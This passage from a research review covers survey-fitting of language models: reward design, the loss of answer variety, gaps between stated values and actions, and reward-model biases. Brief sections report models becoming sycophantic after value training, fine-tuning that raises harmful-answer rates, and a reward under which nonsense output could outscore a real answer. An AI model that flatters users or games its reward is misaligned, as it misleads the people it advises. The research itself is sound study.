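**Smoothing and clipping.** The log-ratio reward can become extreme when a share is close to zero. Luo and colleagues add half an answer to the count for each option, so with eight answers and five options, an option the model never gave counts as 5%. They also limit the reward to between −2 and 2. Without a limit, an answer that nobody in the cell gave could earn about −12 and outweigh the other rewards in the group. The limit matters most in small cells. An answer that 5% of a population would give is missing from 60% of ten-person samples, so the model shouldn't receive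 a large penalty for giving it.

Smoothing can't help with an answer the model never samples, because only sampled answers earn rewards. In the worked example, penalising option 3 would raise the probabilities of options 1 and 5 only in proportion to their tiny starting values. Some supervised training beforehand on examples that include the rare answers is a more direct way to get the model to use them.

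An answer that the program can't read needs a lower reward than any ordinary answer. Luo and colleagues give it 0 under the share reward, which is only just low enough, because an answer that nobody gave also earns 0. Under the log-ratio reward, 0 would be too high. Option 3 in the example earns −0.69, so the model would earn more by writing nonsense than by choosing that option. Luo and colleagues use −2 for this reward, and Ma and colleagues use −1.5 in their combined reward. Arabi and colleagues treat unreadable text as one more option with a target share of zero.

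**Mixing rewards.** The weights matter more than they seem to, because the parts have different scales. In Berdoz and colleagues' reward, reasoning that is 100 tokens too long costs as much as a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues give the match and difference rewards equal weight, but the match reward is the stronger of the two. Suppose the model can't tell respondents apart, and the difference reward has weight $w$ against 1 for the match reward. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, all the options it uses then earn the same on average when

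$$q_k = p_k + \frac{p_k - 1/K}{w}$$

as long as no share comes out negative. With equal weights in the five-option example, the model settles at 0, 20, 60, 20 and 0%. Nobody is left at the ends of the scale, which may help explain why the combined reward had about nine times the divergence of supervised training. With $w = 4$, the model settles at 7.5, 20, 45, 20 and 7.5%, much closer to people's answers. A researcher who mainly needs the distribution should therefore give the difference reward several times the weight of the match reward, and check that accuracy doesn't fall too far.

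## What fitting does to the variety of answers

Training that rewards a model for matching individual people favours the most common answer, so a model can become more accurate while its answers become more alike. It can lose variety within a group, differences between groups, or the links between one person's answers, and it can lose any one of these while keeping the others.

Suppose a survey asks equal numbers of young and old people whether they approve of two behaviors on a bus, making phone calls and eating. For each behavior, 80% of the young and 40% of the old approve. Within each age group, people who approve of one behavior usually approve of the other.

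- Model A answers "approve" for every young person and "disapprove" for every old one. Nobody disagrees with anyone of the same age, and the gap between the ages is 100 points instead of 40.
- Model B approves 60% of the time for everyone. The overall share is right, but age makes no difference.
- Model C approves 80% of the time for the young and 40% for the old, but picks its two answers separately. Both shares are right in both groups, but too many of its simulated people accept phone calls and object to eating.

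Over the whole population, the dispersion ratio on the phone question is 1.02 for Model A and exactly 1 for the other two models, so it does not reveal any of the three faults.

### Variety within a country

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Rojin Ziaei measured how much variety models keep within each of 12 countries. The test used 10,000 answers that WVS respondents had given to six questions, on subjects such as confidence in the government and whether homosexuality is justifiable. Each prompt used about 60 words to describe a respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and position on two broad value scales. The models gave one answer per respondent at temperature 0. Ziaei calculated the dispersion ratio for each combination of country and question and averaged the ratios.

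Eleven of the models had no survey training, and five had trained on 15 other WVS questions. The table shows some of them, along with two simple rules. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu 3 from Llama 3.1 and released a version from each stage of training, so Ziaei could see at which stage the variety disappeared.

| Model or rule | Accuracy | Dispersion ratio | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
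| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after supervised instruction training | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| The same, then DPO on the WVS | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen, supervised on the WVS | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, DPO on the WVS | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, GRPO with a match reward | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
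| Qwen, GRPO with a share reward | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Commonest answer to each question | 52.6% | 0 | – |
| Commonest answer in each country | 63.2% | 0 | – |

The biggest loss of variety happened before any survey training. The original Llama model had only learned to predict text, and its answers varied more than people's, with a ratio of 1.22. The first stage of turning it into an assistant cut the ratio to 0.59 and raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average error also fell, from 1.12 to 0.93 points on the answer scale, so some of the lost variety was probably noise. The seven models outside this lineage that had no survey training had ratios between 0.58 and 0.87.

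Training on the WVS then raised accuracy but further reduced the variety of answers. The standard deviation of the most accurate model's answers was half that of people's answers, so the variance was a quarter. Its Wasserstein distance still improved because its answers were closer to the right part of the scale. However, a rule that always gave the most common answer in the respondent's country would have been right more often than the model. This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the rule takes its answers from the test data and the model had never trained on these questions.

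The ratio can differ greatly between countries, which the averages don't show. The most accurate model had a ratio of 0.70 to 0.87 in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 0.25 in Kenya, 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 had nearly the same ratio in the five Western countries (1.21) as in the other seven (1.22), but after the first stage the ratios were 0.81 and 0.43. The Qwen models had almost no gap between the two groups, so training doesn't always produce one.

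A single question can change these figures a lot. The most accurate model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents when asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. People's answers in Kenya averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.95. GPT-4o also gave everyone the same answer, while Qwen after DPO on the WVS varied about as much as people did. Nearly all people gave the same answer about the importance of family, so the models lost little variety by giving a single answer there.

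### Why a higher temperature did not help

Testing at temperature 0 could have hidden variety in the models' probabilities, so Ziaei retested the two DPO models at temperatures up to 1. At temperature 1, only 3.7% of Tulu's answers changed, and its ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For Qwen, 7.1% of answers changed, and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Both models had come to put nearly all their probability on a single answer to each question.

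The DPO formula suggests a reason. Like Kolluri and colleagues, Ziaei preferred each respondent's own answer to someone else's. If 60% of otherwise identical people approve of a phone call and 40% disapprove, "approve" wins 60% of the comparisons. The loss is then lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(\text{approve})}{\pi(\text{disapprove})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{approve})}{\pi_0(\text{disapprove})}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

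Ziaei used $\beta = 0.05$, so the last factor is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. A model that started at even odds would end up giving "approve" a probability above 99.9%. Real training stops well before this point, but it moves the model in that direction.

Supervised training on individual answers has its lowest loss when the model reproduces the 60 to 40 split, so sampling from a supervised model might restore more variety. Ziaei tested the supervised Qwen model only at temperature 0, where even a model that had learned the split perfectly would approve every time. The Qwen model's ratio of 0.68 is therefore weak evidence about what it learned.

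### How much variety should a best guess lose?

Some loss is unavoidable for a model that makes a single best guess from a description. The law of total variance divides the variance of people's answers $Y$ into two parts, where $X$ is the description:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

The variance in people's answers has two parts, which are how much the average answer changes from one description to another and how much people with the same description disagree. A model that gives the average answer for each description keeps only the first part, so its dispersion ratio is the square root of the share of variance that the description explains. Ziaei estimated this ratio at 0.31 on average by comparing people with matching descriptions in 462,000 WVS records, which means the descriptions explain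 only about a tenth of the variance.

The law doesn't set a minimum for these models, although Ziaei treats 0.31 as one. The law applies to a model that can give an answer between the options, such as 2.7, but a survey model has to choose one of the options. Choosing each group's most common option can leave less variety than the law predicts, or more. If 60% of every group approves, the model gives the same answer for every group, which leaves no variety. Model A chose the most common answer for each age group, and its answers varied slightly more than people's did.

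The argument explains why pursuing accuracy tends to reduce variety, and why a ratio below 1 at temperature 0 is not in itself a fault. But it doesn't explain the gap between Western and other countries. Averaging Ziaei's country estimates gives an expected ratio of 0.34 for the Western countries and 0.28 for the others, whereas the most accurate model's ratios were 0.76 and 0.33. Its ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were below the estimates (0.11 against 0.31 in Nigeria), and Ziaei concludes that the model failed to reproduce differences that the descriptions could have predicted. That is plausible, though a rule that picks the most common answer would do the same wherever one answer dominates.

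The Western countries are also at about twice their estimates, perhaps because models react too strongly to the description. Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested this explanation in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They gave two models 31 facts about each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and asked 15 attitude questions. They then used the same regression to predict the respondents' answers and the models' answers from those facts. In the table, 1 is the total variance of people's answers.

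| Part of the variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the description | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

A model that gave the average answer for each description would have a total of 0.192. Both models varied far more than that, but descriptions changed their answers two to three times as much as they changed people's, and the models lacked most of the disagreement found among people with the same description. Some of the variation in people's answers is random error, but the gap remained when Suchecki and Florès assumed that error made up half of the human variance.

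Total variance can therefore look almost right, as Gemini's does, when two large errors partly cancel out. Asking again didn't restore the missing variety either. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 people, the variation between runs was only 12% of the unpredictable variance in people's answers.

### Differences between groups

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, looked at whether models still distinguish countries after survey training. They trained six small models on the WVS answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, and tested them on 80 others per country with the same 31 questions. Their diversity score measures how far apart a model's answers to the same question are for two personas from different countries, averaged over many pairs. On a question without ordered options, two different answers score 100 and two identical ones score 0. On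 an ordered scale, nearby answers get a low score.

People scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. The models' agreement with individual respondents nevertheless rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points. On a typical question, people used 3.6 different options and the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7. Models trained without data from the United States and Australia showed much the same drop in variety.

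But the diversity score also picks up disagreement *within* countries. If 60% approve and 40% disapprove in every country, two people from different countries disagree 48% of the time, so the score is 48 with no cultural difference. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, so a model that had learned those shares perfectly would always answer "approve" and score 0. They used only supervised training, and sampling answers from models trained this way might have revealed the probabilities they had learned. The fall from 17.5 or more to below 11 is real, but much of the gap between the models' scores and 37.9 could come from the way the models answered.

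Not every result fits this explanation. More than half of the people (53.8%) said they trust people of another nationality "somewhat", which makes it both the most common answer and the median. Any sensible best guess would therefore be "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is how neural networks learn. Training tends to produce simple solutions that use few independent directions in a network's internal activity, which is called low-rank bias. Survey training may therefore leave too few directions to represent many cultures separately. As evidence, they recorded the 100 most active units in each layer for each question. In most cases, less than 10% of the units that were active before training were still active afterwards, and the trained models mostly used a smaller set of units.

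This is suggestive at best. The flattening could have caused the narrowing, since a model that gives nearly the same answer to everyone might well use fewer units. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not establish a cause. A better test would vary only the number of directions training can change and measure whether the variety returns.

Models can also invent or exaggerate group differences. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* compared differences between demographic groups in a Korean survey with those among simulated people. The simulations matched the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. In the 90-society study, models made societies look too similar, but Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that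 three models made the gap between US Democrats and Republicans 1.4 to 2.2 times its real size.

### How one person's answers fit together

Bang and colleagues also used three American surveys to compare how answers were correlated among real and simulated people. Their prompts gave each respondent's age, sex, race, education, party and ideology. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the simulated people as among the real ones. The simulated voters rarely disagreed with their party on any issue, as real voters often do. The newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most extreme on every measure, though Bang and colleagues tested it on only one survey.

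Taking a single best guess loses variety, but that can't be the whole reason the correlations were too strong, because the two open models drew their answers at random from their probabilities. If those probabilities had been right, drawing each answer separately would usually have made the correlations too *weak*, as with Model C. The profile, especially party, had too much influence. This also happens outside politics. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), simulated people shared the misinformation they believed much more consistently than real people, who may also share a story because it is funny or to please their friends.

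A model can match people's answers to each question more closely while matching the links between answers to different questions less closely. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small language model, answer for ten groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. It tested persona prompts against OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 trained on posts from each group's Reddit forums. The study collected 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions. OpinionGPT came closer to people's answer distributions for eight of the ten groups. Its answers varied more than those from the persona prompts, and often more than people's.

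The study then calculated each group's average answer to each question with ordered options, and measured how strongly the averages for each pair of questions correlated across the groups. It compared these correlations with those in the human data.

| Comparison with the human pattern | Single questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Persona prompt | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Human answers, one half against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

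Neither method came close to matching people. The persona prompt's lead is small, and on single questions OpinionGPT was closer in the size of the correlations. These figures describe how the averages of ten groups move together, so they can't show whether one person's answers are coherent. Since OpinionGPT was trained on Reddit rather than surveys, the result is only a reason to suspect that training on one survey question at a time may not reproduce the links between questions.

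### Why one distribution reward reduced variety

The share reward in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* reduced the variety of answers, whereas the reward that Ma and colleagues built from the share of people who gave each answer improved the fit, but the two experiments differ in almost every way.

| | Ziaei | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an answer | People's share, divided by the largest share | People's share minus the model's share, plus a match reward |
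| Whose share | The respondent's country | One of the respondent's groups, picked at random |
| Model | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen3-4B, after some supervised training |
| Training data | 50,000 answers to 15 questions, 12 countries | 169,125 answers to 174 questions, United States |
| Answers in the test | One, at temperature 0 | Sampled |

The reward is the most likely cause. Ziaei's reward doesn't account for how often the model gives each answer, so the most common answer gets a reward of 1 however often the model gives it. That reward is also the same for every respondent in a country, so using the rest of the respondent's description doesn't increase it.

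Temperature 0 hides variety, but it can't explain the fall, because Ziaei tested the untrained Qwen model in the same way and its ratio was 0.73. The model and the questions can't explain it either, because Ziaei's match reward used the same ones and left the ratio at 0.70. The share-reward run also used larger batches of examples, so the difference between the two results may not be due to the rewards alone.

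Ziaei argues that the match reward failed because the randomness of survey answers gave training no steady direction. That seems doubtful, since the match reward of Ma and colleagues raised accuracy on equally random answers. The smaller batches and the lack of supervised training beforehand could also explain the failure.

The contrast in results is also smaller than it appears. Ziaei's share reward improved the fit by one measure, lowering the Wasserstein distance from 1.01 to 0.84. Ma and colleagues did not report a dispersion ratio, so their lower divergence doesn't show how much spread the model recovered. Training Ziaei's model on the same data with the difference reward, then sampling its answers, would show whether the choice of reward explains the contrast.

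### Checks to run

The easiest way to check whether a model has learned the variety in people's answers is to sample its answers at temperature 1 as well as taking the likeliest one. If the variety returns in the samples, the model had learned it. Researchers should also report the variance within groups and between groups separately, alongside the same figures for people, because the model's total variance can match people's even when neither part does.

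Random answers are also varied, so more variety is not always better. Bang and colleagues detect randomness by asking the same question twice. Over ten days, 8.1% of people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint. When the researchers made Qwen's personas more varied with a higher temperature, life stories or an instruction to avoid stereotypes, 14.9 to 18.1% of the personas' answers crossed it.

To judge how well a language model reproduces the links between answers, it helps to compare it with a baseline that contains no language model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that draws whole sets of answers with the right share of each answer to each question and the right correlations between questions. Fitting it requires human answers to the same questions. If researchers have those answers and the language model does no better than the copula, they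 don't need the language model.

Changing the order of the questions can reveal a fault without any human data. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, built simulated respondents one answer at a time, using each answer to help predict the next. If a model's probabilities describe a single population, the order makes no difference. It did in both cases they tested. When the two orders give distributions $P$ and $Q$, and $H$ is the distribution among people,

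$$\max\{TV(P,H),\,TV(Q,H)\} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,TV(P,Q)$$

If the two orders differ by 10 points, at least one of them is wrong by 5 or more. Agreement proves much less, because both could contain the same error.

### Remedies and what they achieved

Ziaei tried replacing a random 5% of the most accurate model's answers with answers from the untrained Qwen model. Ziaei also tested two changes to the prompt on GPT-4o. In one, Ziaei told the model to answer as a randomly chosen person who fits the description. In the other, Ziaei asked it for a distribution of answers, and a program drew one answer from that distribution.

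| Method | Accuracy | Dispersion ratio | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS-trained Tulu 3 | 58.3% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| The same, with 5% of answers from Qwen | 57.0% | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 51.2% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, "random person" prompt | 45.2% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, draw from a stated distribution | 39.5% | 1.34 | 0.57 |

Mixing raised Nigeria's ratio from 0.13 to 0.36 on this test set, but a few stray answers can raise the ratio without representing anyone. If a model answers 1 for everybody on a ten-point scale and 5% of the answers change to 6, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.1, more than half the spread among Nigerians on the question about wife-beating. In a separate trial on 1,995 answers, an even mixture of the two models had an almost perfect ratio of 0.98, but its Wasserstein distance was worse than that of Tulu alone (0.70 compared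 with 0.60).

The stated distributions improved the fit most, but they made the answers too varied. Answers about the importance of family varied twice as much as people's. Random draws normally lower accuracy, so the drop is not an argument against this method.

None of these methods repairs the links between answers. Bang and colleagues tried to do so by giving each persona lasting traits, drawn at random: a level of interest in politics, a set of priorities among six values, and statements such as that it is more conservative on climate policy than most people with the same general politics. Personas with less interest in politics depart from their party more often. The method then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match published results for each party.

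On one survey with Qwen, correlations between unrelated opinions fell to 1.10 times the human level, and the personas were 95% as consistent as people when asked again. Bang and colleagues made other personas about as consistent, but the correlations for those were around 1.6 to 1.9 times the human level. The method worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose probabilities aren't available and which applied each quirk too uniformly to every question on a subject. When totals were matched for each party, a plain instruction to hold mixed views came closer to the human correlations than the method did.

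The quirks are invented, so this method can make a simulated population more realistic but can't improve the prediction for any particular person. Huang (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, instead uses real respondents' data to learn how answers to different questions are related. One model predicts the answer shares for each question, and a second fills in whole questionnaires, predicting each answer from the earlier ones. A final step adjusts the completed questionnaires until their answer shares match the first model's predictions. On two social surveys, Huang's method reproduced patterns across several questions more accurately than simulating each question separately, and its accuracy on single questions was similar.

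## Whether agreement on surveys carries over to conversation

People rarely ask an assistant survey questions. They describe a situation and ask what to do, or give it a task without mentioning the norms that apply. A model whose survey answers about phone calls on the bus match a population's could still give a passenger advice that most of that population would find odd.

### Predicting a norm, stating it and following it

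A model can predict a norm, endorse it, or follow it. It predicts the norm if it correctly estimates that most Americans accept phone use on public transport. It endorses the norm if it answers "yes" when asked whether phone use there is acceptable. It follows the norm if, when arranging a user's day, it treats the bus ride home as an acceptable time for a call. The models that accurately estimated average American ratings had shown only that they could predict norms.

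Economists make a similar distinction between stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies it to language models, defining a model's stated preferences as the principles it gives in reply to general questions and its revealed preferences as the patterns in its choices in concrete scenarios. People's stated and revealed preferences often differ too.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with their actions, using 14,800 actions linked to values across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The actions often failed to match the stated values, and the mismatch varied considerably between scenarios and models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in conversations where a user wants advice.

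The size of the gap between a model's stated values and its choices in scenarios depends on how researchers measure it. Most tests make the model choose between two options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that allowing a neutral answer when the model states its values filters out weak preferences, and the remaining ones agree much better with its choices in scenarios. It also finds that when a neutral answer is allowed in the scenarios, many models answer "depends" almost every time, and the correlation falls to around zero or below. "It depends" is often a sensible answer about a norm, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a model contradicts itself.

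### Training on value ratings

Survey training would be of little use for an assistant if it changed only the model's survey answers. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested whether it changes anything else. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten broad values, such as security, achievement and conformity, from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They had three small models rate each statement from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a version of each model to rate that value's statements 1 and all other statements as before. They also trained a control version of each model in the same way, but with its original ratings for every statement.

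On new statements, the ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The main test of behaviour used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses a friend a large loan. A reader who cares a lot about security would side with the poster, while one who cares little about it would be more likely to blame them. GPT-4o labelled each post with a value and the verdicts that high and low commitment to it would suggest. Two people checked 290 of the labels and rated the values 4.1 out of 5 and the verdicts 4.4.

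The models gave probabilities for three verdicts: in the wrong, not in the wrong, and neutral. Nie and colleagues scored the change from the control version as

$$\text{gain} = \Delta p_{\text{low}} - \Delta p_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{other}}$$

where "low" and "high" are the verdicts that fit low and high commitment to the value. Moving 10 percentage points from the high verdict to the low one gives a gain of 20, so the gains below look larger than the changes in probability behind them.

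| Value trained down | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Average, weighted by posts | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

Survey training changed the verdicts, but unevenly. Excluding security, Qwen's average would be about 9.5. Two alternatives built from the same statements, DPO and adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity, had average gains between −3.6 and 1.2.

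The models' survey ratings for conformity fell by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but their verdicts didn't shift to match. Nie and colleagues suspected the wording of the conformity statements, three quarters of which contained words such as "follow", "obey" or "rules". Statements about most other values more often described doing something. When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity statements in more active language, the gains became positive in all three models (2.0 to 3.6). Rewriting the statements for three other values in the language of restraint lowered their gains in every model.

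This supports the explanation, but it also shows how easily the transfer can be lost when the statements are reworded. For universalism, the rewriting changed Qwen's gain from 14.6 to −11.8, although the new statements were supposed to mean the same thing. Many everyday norms are about restraint, such as not shouting on a bus, so training on norm ratings may run into the same difficulty.

Nie and colleagues also tested some of the models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records ethical violations as well as points. Models trained to give achievement less weight scored fewer points and committed fewer violations. Training against power had mixed effects, perhaps because the statements described legitimate influence while the games record power-seeking. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by about 2 points at most.

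Both tests still had the model choose from a list. The training also made a much larger change than fitting a model to a population would. It pushed a value to the bottom of the scale, whereas the models in the 90-society study were off by less than one point on average. Correcting errors that small might barely change a model's advice.

### What else value training changes

Training on one value can affect others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception. They took existing pairs of responses to the same request, had a language model label the values in each response, and used DPO to train the models to favour whichever response expressed the target value.

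The trained models also expressed related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer. But training on each of the 15 values made their language more human-like, and the models became more validating and more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Sycophancy is a bad trait in an adviser on social norms, because a passenger who has been shouting into a phone may need to hear that other people minded.

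The labels were imperfect. Human annotators found the target value in 77% of the responses they checked, but in only 38% of those labelled as empathetic. The training sets ranged in size from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy, so the effects of different values are hard to compare.

Fitting a model to a population's values creates another problem when some of those values harm people. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with models that simply follow a harmful persona. Fine-tuning lowered the harmfulness score by 0.15 for Qwen3-8B and 0.37 for Qwen3-14B, and kept the score for faithfulness to the persona above 0.63. The models were safest without adaptation, but then they did not follow the persona. Adding DPO made the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models even less harmful, but also less faithful to the persona.

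Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that, after such fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers rose from 11.7% to 21.3% for Mistral 7B and from 2.4% to 4.7% for Qwen 7B. Arora and colleagues found the opposite for positive values, so a developer can't assume that survey training is neutral.

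### Advice on Danish dilemmas

Kostiuk and colleagues tested models on real requests for advice. They collected 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes of *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme that has run since 2003, in which guests, usually three, advise listeners. In one dilemma, a man's wife hardly ever takes off her headphones, even on the sofa with the family, and their children often have to speak to her twice. He asks whether he may set a limit. A survey can measure how appropriate people find headphones in that situation, but that rating doesn't settle whether he should confront her or put up with it.

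The models received only the dilemma, in Danish, with a question such as "What should I do?" A language model then turned each reply, and the panel's discussion, into a list of actions that the speaker advised or advised against. For example, "Don't sign the document" became "sign the document", marked as not advised. A second model matched actions across the two lists, but only if they involved the same steps in the same order, the same people and the same conditions.

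Let $A$ be the number of matched actions on which the model and the panel take the same side, $C$ the number on which they take opposite sides, and $n_{\text{model}}$ and $n_{\text{panel}}$ the lengths of the lists. The two agreement scores are

$$\text{stated agreement} = \frac{A}{n_{\text{model}} + n_{\text{panel}}} \qquad\qquad \text{explicit agreement} = \frac{A}{A + C}$$

Suppose the panel mentions eight actions, which is about average, and the model mentions six. Five of the model's actions match the panel's, and the two sides agree on four of these. Stated agreement is 4/14, or 0.29, and explicit agreement is 4/5, or 0.80. If the model adds ten suggestions that the panel never mentioned, stated agreement falls to 0.17 and explicit agreement doesn't change. When each action has one match, even a list identical to the panel's gets a stated agreement of 0.5, so the average of the two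 scores can't exceed 0.75.

Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, scored highest on that average, 0.046 above Gemma 3 27B. Gemma, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were within 0.006 of each other, too close to rank. Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored another 0.032 lower. Agreement was highest on problems such as noisy neighbours and shared living.

Mistral Small also scored higher than the much larger Mistral Large. Mistral Small gave shorter and vaguer advice, while Mistral Large tended to write long lists of instructions. Because stated agreement penalises extra suggestions, some of Mistral Small's lead may come from this difference in style rather than a better grasp of Danish norms. Gemma was one of the models tested and was also used to match the actions, which could have raised its score.

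Annotators also found problems in 74 of 300 written-out dilemmas, most often missing information, and mistakes in 4.2% of 1,095 matching decisions.

The main scores compare the models with the panel's advice, so they don't show how well a second group of Danes would have matched it. The panel's guests are celebrities, politicians and other public figures. The producers vary their age, gender, occupation and region, but three guests are not a representative sample of the population, and they may avoid controversial opinions on air. The editors also choose dilemmas that make good radio. The panel's advice is best understood as what well-known Danes are comfortable recommending in public. That may be closer to a shared standard than private survey answers are, but it can't be weighted to match the country's population.

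### Using a norm that nobody mentions

Norms also affect what a request means. If someone serving drinks asks for "a mug", they want a clean one, but someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces SNIC, a test built from such cases. It has 9,000 short scenes, each with five to eight objects and an ambiguous request, and the model has to pick the object the speaker means.

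Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 chose the expected object in about 44% of scenes on average. When the prompt listed the norms, the average rose to 70.5%. GPT-4.1 improved from 59.6% to 99.6%, so it could apply the norms almost perfectly but often didn't when the prompt left them out.

People did not always choose the expected object either. Abrams and colleagues tried 120 scenes on 210 participants and built the test from the 51 in which the expected object won or tied for the most votes. Even then, only half of the responses named that object alone, and another third named it together with others. The list of norms therefore also revealed to the models which of several plausible readings the test counted as correct. The result is stronger evidence that stating a norm helps models than that they lack social sense.

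### The reward models that train assistants

A fitted model may go through further training before release, often with a general reward model rather than a reward computed directly from survey answers. If the reward model favours different norms, this training could undo the fit.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models that score responses and examined five closely. One task described a situation and two possible actions, one of which broke a social norm that the prompt didn't state. The five models preferred the acceptable action in 88 to 95% of cases. That is far better than the results on SNIC, but this task had only two options, and one of them spelled out the violation. The models also preferred the safe response in 84 to 92% of pairs and the ethical one in 70 to 75%.

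The ethics scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On properly paired common-sense cases, one 70-billion-parameter model chose correctly 39.4% of the time with the standard prompt and 99.6% with an explicit instruction.

Biases in opposite directions also cancelled out in the averages. Ghazaryan and Dönmez paired sentences that confirmed a stereotype with ones that contradicted it. Their figures imply that a popular reward model, Skywork-8B, preferred the contradicting sentence 49% of the time overall, which looks neutral. But the share was 36% for gender, 42% for occupations, 57% for race and 60% for religion. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite.

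A reward model's rank on RewardBench, the standard test of such models, only partly predicts how well it handles ethics and avoids stereotypes. Across 24 models, higher rank correlated at 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, morality and ethics. The correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and −0.37 for gender, though the gender figure could be due to chance.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model can follow the values of a particular person or population, which none of these tasks measures. They combined 18 value profiles based on the World Values Survey, each containing about 200 statements, with 16 sets of style preferences, such as for short or warm replies. GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies to 24 questions, and six models had to choose the reply that suited the user.

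The best result was 75% when the models had the whole profile and over 99% when they had only the relevant facts. The higher figure is partly due to selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 always judged correctly when it had those facts. Still, the drop to 75% shows that the models could use a relevant value when they saw it alone but had trouble finding it among 200 others.

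Without a profile, the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, for example by preferring replies that gave God and national pride little importance. Of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents, 29% fall into the secular, self-expressive quarter of the value map and 41% into the opposite quarter. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the preferred style, the models chose style more often, by 33 percentage points on average. Reward models like these could rate a well-phrased reply above one that fits the population's norms.

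The replies in *EVALUESTEER* are synthetic, and nobody trained an assistant with these reward models to see whether it would pick up their lean. The risk that it would is greatest for a model fitted to a religious or traditional population.

### Values in real conversations

Developers can also examine what a model does after release. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample covered three models and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

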